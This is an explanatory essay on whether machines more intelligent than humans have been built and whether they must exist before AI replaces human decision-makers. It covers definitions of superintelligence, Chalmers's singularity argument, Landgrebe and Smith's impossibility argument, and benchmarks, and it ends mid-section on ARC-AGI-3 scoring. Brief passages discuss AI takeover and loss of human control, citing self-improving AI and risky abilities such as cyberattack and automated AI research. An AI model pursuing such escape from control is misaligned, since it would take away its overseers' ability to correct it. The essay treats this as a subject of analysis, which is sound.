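# Have machines more intelligent than humans been built, and must they be before AI replaces human decision-makers?

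## What "more intelligent than humans" means, and the objection that no such machine exists

Superintelligence is the usual name for a machine that far exceeds people across virtually all cognitive tasks. Mathematicians and philosophers have discussed such machines since at least the 1960s, and the discussion has become practical now that AI systems write software, prove theorems and advise on decisions. It concerns whether anyone has built a machine more intelligent than humans, and whether anyone must do so before machines take over decisions that people now make. The systems in dispute are mostly large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can then write, calculate and carry out long tasks on a computer.

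On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Two days later Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and has an AI business of his own, wrote on the social network X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. He welcomed readers to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technology. Musk named no model and gave no evidence, as El Cronista (2026) pointed out. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied within hours that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He wrote that nobody has level-5 autonomous driving, meaning a car that needs no human help in any conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot can come close to what an eight-year-old does with no training (NDTV, *AI's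 Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

The two men were applying different standards, and each could be right by his own. Musk pointed to a single result that no person had reached. He had used other standards in 2024, when Fortune (2024) quoted him as expecting AI "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025, and smarter than every human on earth within five years. LeCun has consistently asked about breadth, bodily skill and speed of learning. He put the same 20-hour driving test to Musk in March 2024, according to VCPost's *Elon Musk Says AI Will 'Probably' be Smarter Than 'All Humans Combined'* (2024). Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* reported an interview that spring in which LeCun said machines will surpass human intelligence eventually, but "it's gonna take a while".

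LeCun's test has a weakness. A reader on X pointed out that the 17-year-old arrives at the first driving lesson with 17 years of training in seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. How fast someone learns depends on what we count as already learned, and this difficulty affects any comparison of learning speed between a child and a machine.

### The objection and its premises

Underneath the quarrel lies an objection to letting AI govern, judge or manage. It has three premises:

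1. AI will displace human decision-makers only if it is more intelligent than they are.
2. Nobody has built a machine more intelligent than humans.
3. Making people more intelligent assumes less than building such a machine does.

Displacement here means that a machine's output settles a decision that a person used to settle, even if a person still formally approves it. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that AI cannot yet displace anyone. Premise 3 recommends improving people through education, drugs, devices or genetics on grounds of parsimony, the preference for the option that rests on fewer unproven assumptions. If premise 1 is false, machines may take over decisions even if premise 2 is true.

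The objection is aimed at proposals like Steven James Bartlett's *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Bartlett, a philosopher and psychologist, takes it for granted that people govern themselves badly, and attributes this partly to cognitive limits. Few people can repeat back more than nine unrelated names or numbers, yet a head of government must weigh the interests of some 196 countries. Each generation also has to relearn what the last one knew. The other causes are psychological: loyalty to one's own group, emotion that escapes rational control, and a taste for political conflict as entertainment. Bartlett argues that machines lack these handicaps. For example, when a driver dies after failing to check for a car coming the wrong way, other drivers learn almost nothing, but a network of driverless cars could pass the lesson to every car in it. People have already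 given up control to machines in financial markets, navigation and advanced aircraft, and Bartlett sees government as a larger case of the same thing.

The weak step is the one from chess and aircraft to government. A chess program has a rule that fixes what winning is, and an autopilot has a course to hold. Bartlett sets aside the debate over what "good government" means as never-ending, but a machine that governs would need some answer to it, and superior memory does not supply one. (He also prints a table of presidential IQs credited to a "Lovenstein Institute". The institute is reported to be a hoax, and the argument is no worse off without the table.)

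It is less clear that the objection refutes Bartlett, who did not claim that the machine existed. He wrote in 2016 that the evolution of powerful AI had barely begun, and he expected governments to adopt it gradually, with false starts. He ends with a version of premise 3, a "second complementary path" on which people recognise their own limitations and remedy them by purely human efforts. But a few pages earlier he says that people have resisted honest self-appraisal for millennia, so his human path also rests on a large assumption.

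Kevin Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his site The Technium, is a good statement of premise 2. Kelly, a technology writer, finds no evidence for five assumptions behind the expectation of a superhuman AI: that AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate, that engineers will make it general-purpose, that human intelligence can run in silicon, that intelligence can grow without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most human problems. He grants that machines beat people in particular respects, as squirrels do when they remember the locations of thousands of acorns, but he denies that these respects add up to a single quantity. He says "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept for the same reason that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla from dullest to brightest.

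That claim is too strong to support the objection. If "smarter than humans" has no meaning, then neither does premise 1, which makes displacement depend on that comparison. Anyone who wants to keep the objection has to rely on Kelly's milder claim that no single machine will outperform people at everything they do, which is empirical and could turn out to be false.

### Three readings of premise 1

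The claim that AI must be more intelligent than humans before it displaces them can be about what people should do, what competition will bring, or what machines could do against people's will. The evidence for each is different, so they need to be considered separately.

Premise 1 could be read as a claim about justification, that people ought to hand over a decision only if the machine is more intelligent than whoever makes it now. This reading fits Bartlett's essay, since he argues that people should cede control. But one of his own examples shows that the condition is too strong as it stands. People gave up arithmetic to one-dollar calculators long ago, and without shame. Nobody thinks a calculator is more intelligent than an accountant, but it is more reliable at sums, and that was enough reason to use it for them. A defender of premise 1 would have to say that some decisions, unlike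 sums, require a broader kind of intelligence. That may well be true of governing a country, but it is much less obvious for approving a loan.

The competitive reading is a prediction, with no claim about what ought to happen. It says that firms, armies and agencies that let machines decide will beat those that don't only if the machines are more intelligent than humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) argues against this. It says that competition removes whatever falls below the performance a particular setting demands, and so favours AI systems that fit the domains that matter over those that cost too much or make too many errors in them. Cost and fit decide the outcome, and general intelligence helps only so far as it improves them. Physical work provides a precedent. Machines have taken over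 a great deal of it, even though, as Kelly's essay observes for another purpose, two centuries of industry have produced no single machine that can beat an average person at everything that person does physically.

Some people also fear a takeover, in which machines displace people against their will. Kelly opens with this fear because audiences ask him about it more than anything else. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, voiced it on the same day as Musk's post. Ziua News' *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026) quoted him as writing that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI that improves itself without constraint, or of one a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. Premise 1 is most plausible in this case, because a machine that takes decisions away from people who resist has to out-plan them, or at least be very hard to stop. But it might not need to be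 better at everything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) identifies three abilities as grave risks in their own right: sophisticated cyberattack, expert virology and fully automated AI research. LeCun's driving test would miss a system that, as the paper remarks, could threaten national security while failing to qualify as human-level because it "cannot fold clothes or drive cars".

### Definitions from Good to Legg and Hutter

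The oldest standard definition is also one of the most demanding, and it comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens by defining such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at that too, and can build a better machine than itself. Good therefore remarked that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. He also thought, in a passage that Roanoke College reproduces, that such machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, a more modest role than the one Bartlett had in mind fifty years later.

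Two features of Good's wording matter for premise 2. The comparison is with the cleverest person in each activity, so beating the average person is not enough. It also covers only intellectual activities, so a machine could meet the definition without being able to do physical tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word "superintelligence" common, gave an equally broad but otherwise looser definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses nearly the same definition, "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". None of these definitions includes a procedure for checking whether a machine meets it.

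Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to put every possible agent on one numerical scale. Intelligence, Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes, measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula turns this into a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

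- $\pi$ is the agent: anything that takes in the history of what it has seen, done and gained so far and picks a next action. It may be a program, or a person pressing buttons.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and gets the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one.
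- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter require that no environment ever pay out more than 1 in all, so that the totals stay finite and comparable.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth.
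- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards stay within the limit. The sum $\Sigma$ runs over all of them, and $\Upsilon$, the capital Greek upsilon, is the score.

The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and predicts 10 is using it, since a complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that reasons this way will do well, on average, across environments that the formula weights by simplicity.

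Legg and Hutter apply their definition to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's expected reward is very high in the chess environment, but that environment has little weight because chess is complex. Deep Blue achieves nothing in nearly every other environment, so its overall score is very low. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, picks the best one nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. This learner would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

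So Kelly is wrong that nobody can define a single scale of intelligence. But this scale may not be able to settle premise 2. No algorithm can calculate $K$ in general, so nobody can calculate the score, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes it as a theoretical definition that does not suit direct tests of real agents. Legg and Hutter did not know what a human would score. They thought people might not score far above some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling input from the human senses.

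*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the weights for making the score depend on the choice of reference computer and for heavily favouring simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Legg and Hutter answer the first criticism in part by noting that switching to another computer adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and that this number is small for reasonable computers. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on the length of its description, so a difference of 20 bits can change the weight a millionfold, which is enough to reorder two agents with different strengths. Part of Kelly's point therefore still holds, because although one can always add different abilities into a total, somebody has to choose how much each ability counts.

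### Narrow superiority and the levels of AGI

Machines can outperform the best humans in one field or kind of task without being intelligent across the board. Chess and Go are the clearest examples of this narrow superiority. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, and DeepMind's AlphaGo later beat champions at Go, a board game with far more possible positions. Today's chess programs are much stronger than any person. But this superiority carries over poorly to other tasks. Legg and Hutter write that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until somebody reprogrammed it.

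Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means a machine at about human level on most cognitive tasks. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine definitions of AGI and concluded that it should not be treated as a single threshold. They instead rate systems separately on performance and generality.

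| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
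| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

From level 2 upwards, the comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is measured against fluent writers of English. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does far better on some. The right-hand column is three years old, and its models are long obsolete.

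Some of the choices behind the table affect the dispute between Musk and LeCun. Morris and colleagues think physical ability makes a system more general, but they don't require it, so a machine without hands could reach level 5. LeCun's point about robots would therefore not count against a claim of superintelligence on this scale. His point about learning to drive in 20 hours might count against it, because Morris and colleagues do require the ability to learn new skills. As for Musk, a proof of one great theorem is at most a level 5 result in the narrow column. Whether a system belongs in the general column depends on everything else it can do.

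They also measure what a system could do, not whether anyone uses it. Law, cost or public distrust may keep a very capable system out of a job for years, while a system with limited abilities, such as the calculator, can be widely used. A rating on this scale is therefore evidence about premise 2, but premise 1 needs a different kind of evidence.

### A bar set at tens of thousands of experts

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026 by a Google DeepMind group that included Legg and Hutter, gives a much more demanding definition of superintelligence. It keeps AGI at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, but compares artificial superintelligence, or ASI, with large organisations. An ASI must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years,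 and it must do so in less time, perhaps a tenth or less. The group's work would amount to at least 100,000 years of expert labour. The ASI must do this across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, which rules out AlphaGo and would rule out any system that excelled only in mathematics.

One further condition looks odd at first: the experts may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Genewein and colleagues put it there to stop the target from moving. People become more capable as their tools improve, and a group with unlimited tools could meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and letting it do the work. Fixing the date keeps AI out of the human team. (They consider a stricter test too, on which adding people to the machine would make no difference to the result, and decide against it.)

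By this standard, premise 2 holds for now. Genewein and colleagues treat ASI as something still to come, and say current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for AGI. But the standard is so high that a machine could fall far short of it and still do better than the person whose decision it takes over, since nobody expects a minister, a judge or a fund manager to outperform ten thousand experts. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system only at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, since no single person is an expert in everything.

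Any threshold of this kind also needs a list of the tasks that count. Google DeepMind researchers wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) as a successor to the levels. The paper criticizes claims about AGI for lacking empirical grounding and offers a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that a system should match.

### Whether human intelligence is general

Goldfeder and colleagues think that human cognition is the wrong thing to copy. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Evolution made humans very good at walking, seeing and handling objects, but left them poor at much else. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, but they say he is bad at chess compared with a program that a competent programmer can write today, and seems good only because humans in general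 are bad at it. In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns a new skill.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Musk had already rejected the idea in December 2025. They argued that human brains are extremely general because, given enough time, memory and data, a brain could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time, memory or data, and that under real limits people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This seems right about people as they are, but it applies equally to machines. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, which is why they expect specialised systems to outperform general ones.

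Each man's theory fits the other's post of November 2026 better than his own. If human brains are as general as Musk says, a machine needs great breadth to surpass them, and one proof cannot show that breadth. LeCun's view that human abilities are specialised would leave no special reason to judge a machine by what an eight-year-old can do. Only his remark about the 20 hours agrees with his paper, because it concerns speed of learning.

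The argument about specialisation makes premise 1 harder to defend, because decision-makers are specialists too. A credit officer estimates whether borrowers will repay, and a radiologist decides whether a shadow on a scan needs a biopsy. Each job uses only a small part of what a person can do, and a machine has to match only that part to compete for it. Premise 1 is more plausible for offices with broader responsibilities, and most plausible for heads of government, whose work Bartlett wanted to hand over first.

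## Theoretical arguments on whether such a machine is possible

Theoretical arguments could prove premise 2, the claim that nobody has built a machine more intelligent than humans, but they could not refute it. If such a machine is impossible, premise 2 is true and will stay true, but showing that one is possible would not show that anyone has built it. Theory could therefore help a defender of the objection more than a critic. But impossibility is hard to prove, and so far nobody has proved it.

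### From the brain to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the case for possibility in numbered steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He needs three claims:

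- Equivalence: there will be AI, within centuries.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.

Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing such as a war, a shortage, a ban or a lack of interest stops people or machines from using their abilities.

Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. The first, from emulation, has three premises. The brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts and their interactions follow laws. People will become able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. A simulation that does so is AI, whether or not it is conscious, because Chalmers measures intelligence here by behaviour alone. The argument depends mostly on the second premise.

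Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. This assumes that people can replicate artificially whatever evolution did. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that our own existence is poor evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. If it evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the beings who wondered about it would all live on that planet. In his reply to commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers took this objection seriously enough to give evolution a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation.

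Extension requires that the first AI come from a method that its makers can easily improve. Brain emulation is not clearly such a method, since a more accurate copy of an average brain is still average. So Chalmers's main argument for the first claim does not lead directly to the second. He answers that emulated brains could run faster and in large numbers, and that experiments on them would help researchers find a better method. The gap matters less now than it did in 2010, because today's leading systems come from machine learning, which he counts as improvable.

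Amplification depends on an increase in intelligence bringing a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But nobody knows whether the gains would stay constant or shrink. If they shrink by half each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

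Chalmers expects large gains in intelligence when machines design other machines, because small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. He compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing comparable. This comparison is weak evidence for a general law about machines that do not exist yet. A teacher in one audience pointed out that the same reasoning would predict an explosion in teaching, since a superb teacher could train even better teachers. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the brain's capacity may impose diminishing returns. Defenders of amplification therefore have to explain why machine design would not face similar limits. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++, his term for AI far more intelligent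 than humans, is possible.

However, the objection's critics don't need AI++, because a single AI+ would make premise 2 false and requires only equivalence and extension. The argument also doesn't need the single scale of intelligence that Kelly rejects. Chalmers restates it using one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a second ability that improves along with it. This matters for replacing decision-makers because better programming might bring better calculation but not wisdom, and Chalmers leaves open how closely such abilities are connected.

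### What more computing power adds

Machines might overtake people even if no machine ever designed a better one. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow as computers improve:

- They can take in and put out information faster. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, or pursue more lines of thought at once.
- Their working memory can be far larger than a person's, and they already memorise large parts of the internet.
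- They can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running.
- Their owners can copy them exactly, along with everything they have learned, and can pause, back up and restart the copies.
- Copies can share experience directly, by replaying one another's records or by pooling the adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings.

A program with the skill of a surgeon could be copied a thousand times overnight, far faster than a surgeon with ten years' training could teach a thousand colleagues. Speed alone could also matter greatly. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in five years. He thinks this being would be many levels beyond us, even if its algorithms were close to the best possible.

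Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to stall around the human level, at least if one counts what many AI systems can do together. They acknowledge that running more copies of a model does not make any one of them more intelligent. Copies with the same blind spot may also all miss the same error. They list disadvantages of AI too, since analogue systems such as brains could in principle use less energy, and the slowness of human speech may be useful because it forces people to form compact ideas about the world and each other. They also allow that current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. Bakshi (2026) goes further in *What General Intelligence Requires*, arguing that neither scaling alone nor any single change of design can produce AGI, though this does not rule out a combination of changes. The six advantages are a good reason to doubt that human intelligence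 is a natural ceiling, but they do not indicate how soon a machine will pass it.

### The argument from non-ergodic systems

The mathematician Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think that AGI is impossible, which implies that anything beyond it is too. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), published in October, restates an argument they have developed since 2019. They argue that computers run algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, in their view, comes from a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment, and mathematics can model such systems only partly and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce what such a system does.

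The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one history, followed for long enough, has the same average as all possible histories taken together:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

Here $X(t)$ is the quantity of interest at time $t$ in a single history, the left side is the limit of its average over time $T$ as $T$ grows, and $E[X]$ is the average across all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith use the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest. Each molecule eventually moves through the whole bottle, so tracking one molecule for long enough gives the same statistics as a snapshot of them all. A process is non-ergodic if the two averages differ, or if the average over time does not converge.

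They illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, which looks like growth of 5% a round. After two rounds, a player who started with $100 is equally likely to have each of four results: $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, which matches 5% growth a round, but three of the four results are losses.

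Over many rounds, a typical player wins about as often as he loses. One win and one loss together multiply his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.95, per round. After 100 rounds the average wealth is roughly $13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents, and only about one player in seven is ahead. A few big winners raise the average, and hardly any player's result is close to it.

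Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A system trained on past data is guaranteed to do well on new data only if both come from the same distribution, meaning that each possibility has the same probability in both. They argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so new data will always come from a different distribution, and good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance on that data.

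This reasoning has two gaps. First, a non-ergodic process need not change its distribution. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the average across both coins is 50% heads, while any single run settles near 90% or 10%. The rules never change, and a program can almost certainly identify the coin from 20 tosses. Peters's gamble is also non-ergodic, and a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith say that Peters's simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, but then something other than non-ergodicity has to explain why mathematics cannot model those systems.

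The other gap is that the lack of a guarantee does not imply failure. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which gets the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter scale. The theory behind it assumes neither ergodicity nor an unchanging environment. AIXI shows that "the best way to act" has a precise meaning even where the past does not reliably predict the future. It does not show that anyone can build such an agent, because no computer can run AIXI.

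### Their answers to two theoretical replies

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith uses the universal approximation theorem, according to which a neural network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is a function from perceptions to actions, some network can imitate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem does not show that training on finite data will ever find the right network. It also covers fixed functions on bounded inputs, whereas living things face open and shifting conditions, and it assumes there is a stable function to find. They are right that the theorem cannot establish that AGI is achievable, though they grant it shows that a network's capacity to represent functions is not the obstacle.

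The other reply comes from physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer, which for him had to be a quantum computer, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, and since the brain is a finite physical system, it seems to follow that a computer can simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith give three answers:

- The principle is a conjecture and nobody has proved it.
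- A simulation would need the equations and the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody can obtain these.
- Even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one history of a non-ergodic system. It would not predict an open environment.

The second answer is the most serious, and it bears directly on Chalmers's emulation argument. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who dispute only that people will ever have the information to emulate the mind. Chalmers's argument does not require simulating every particle, because the emulation has to reproduce behaviour only approximately. When another critic raised the brain's complexity, Chalmers allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections well, another century for the remaining structure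 that matters, and a third for the body and its environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Nobody knows how much detail is enough, so neither side has settled the matter.

The third answer is weak. A person is also one history of a non-ergodic system. An exact simulation of a judge's brain would decide cases as well as the judge does, even though it would not predict the future of society.

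### Whether a machine must copy the brain

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about reproducing human intelligence, but a machine might outperform people by working differently. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport makes this objection to their earlier book, quoting the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still do not understand feathers, but we can fly. Landgrebe and Smith's answer is that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to work, since drugs or psychiatric illness can disrupt it by affecting only part of the brain. This shows that the human design depends on its parts, but another design may depend on different ones, just as aeroplanes fly without the feathers that birds need.

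Rapaport also separates two meanings of "cannot". It could mean that mathematicians have no method for modelling complex systems now, or that it is logically impossible for them ever to have one. Turing proved an impossibility of the second kind when he showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, which instead cites the doubts of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg about a revolution in mathematics. The 2026 paper does not supply a proof either. In it, Landgrebe and Smith predict, perhaps correctly, that mathematicians will not create the necessary mathematics, because they do not think the human mind is capable of it.

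### Whether people face the same limit

Human decision-makers also struggle if the future does not resemble the past. A finance minister sees only one history of one economy and cannot rerun it to find out what another budget would have done. Rapaport observes that people also act on incomplete models of the world, and manage imperfectly. He applies this to driverless cars, which Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book must have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers do not meet that standard, so he would instead compare the total number of serious accidents involving human drivers with the number involving driverless cars.

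Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. People sometimes cope well with situations that nobody has met before. But Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they must accept that some physical mechanism makes this possible, and they have not shown why only living things can have it. They would say that engineers cannot build what they cannot model. Yet evolution produced brains without a model, and Chalmers notes that artificial evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence without anyone first understanding the human mind.

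Replacing human decision-makers requires even less than this, since a machine may only have to handle new situations about as well as the person who decides now. Non-ergodicity makes the job harder for both, but we can't infer from it which will make more mistakes.

### What the argument rules out

Arguments that such a machine is impossible are easiest to test against what machines have done since. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no machine could master human dialogue in full generality. Their reasons were that dialogues do not fit any known type of mathematical model, that nobody could collect enough examples, and that speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid. They wrote that nothing close to an emulation of dialogue then existed.

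Since then, several researchers have run Turing tests, in which judges exchange text with a person and a machine and have to say which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges had five-minute conversations and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for a person.

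Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a longer test in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because so little of the text that models learn from is in Finnish. Their 36 judges could ask anything, in games of 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 could not decide. The sample is small, so judges in general might do somewhat better than chance, and the typical judge asked only about five questions. Many wrongly took slang as a sign of a human author. Judges who probed the known weaknesses of language models were right more often than wrong.

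These results do not strictly refute the 2019 paper, because Landgrebe and Smith had already rejected Turing's own test as a criterion for AGI. But they also wrote that a machine with AGI should be able to discuss an open-ended variety of topics without the human making special efforts, and the Finnish games come closer to that than their argument would suggest.

Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper makes the clearer prediction that machines will not cope with sequences of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude produced theirs in November 2026, so the model cannot have copied it from its training data. Landgrebe and Smith may mean sequences that differ in kind from anything in training, but then a critic can say after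 every success that the task was familiar after all. To their credit, they propose tests with data that developers have not seen, but such a test could count against their prediction only if somebody specified in advance how unfamiliar a task must be.

Even if some version of the argument is sound, AI could still replace many human decision-makers. The 2019 paper accepts that narrow AI can be useful, and says that processing loan applications or insurance claims does not normally require dialogue. It adds that a machine would have to understand the documents exactly to make no more errors than people do. A bank or an insurer can test that claim by comparing the machine's error rate with people's.

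### Limits on any intelligence

A superhuman machine could still be ignorant of many things and unable to do many others. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any intelligence, however much computing power it had. Some come from physics, since no signal travels faster than light and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Others come from logic and mathematics, since some problems can't be solved by any program and others would take impossibly long to solve.

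The limits that matter most to a decision-maker are more ordinary. Measurements have finite precision and nobody has all the relevant facts, which limits what anyone can predict or control. Building things takes time, energy and materials. Experiments also take time unless a computer can simulate them accurately enough, and Genewein and colleagues say this may not be possible for systems such as economies and societies. A machine that set tax rates would still have to wait to see how people responded, as finance ministries do now.

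These limits do not imply that machine intelligence must stop near human ability. Many of the mathematical limits concern worst cases, and approximate solutions often work well in practice. Genewein and colleagues also caution that it is hard to tell from their list whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

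## Benchmarks and work tests with human baselines

Theory doesn't settle whether anyone has built a machine more intelligent than humans, so the evidence has to come from giving people and machines the same tasks. Suppose a model diagnoses 90% of a set of cases correctly and doctors diagnose 80%. The model is better at diagnosis only if the cases resemble those that doctors see, the marking rewards correct diagnoses, and the doctors were competent and trying. Both sides also need the same records, time and reference books. If the doctors had five minutes a case and no books, the gap may come from those conditions.

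Even a fair test compares people and machines only on its own tasks. To refute premise 2, a critic would need many different kinds of tests, or one test of an ability that underlies the other abilities. The best-known attempt at such a single test is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that measures how efficiently a player learns something entirely new.

### The ARC-AGI-3 games

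In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player is not told what the keys do or what counts as winning.

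The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Players need only what the designers call core knowledge, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and players can learn how the patrols behave only by playing. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

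The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each completed level it is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

- $h$ is the human baseline, the median number of moves among the people who completed that level.
- $a$ is the number of moves the model took.

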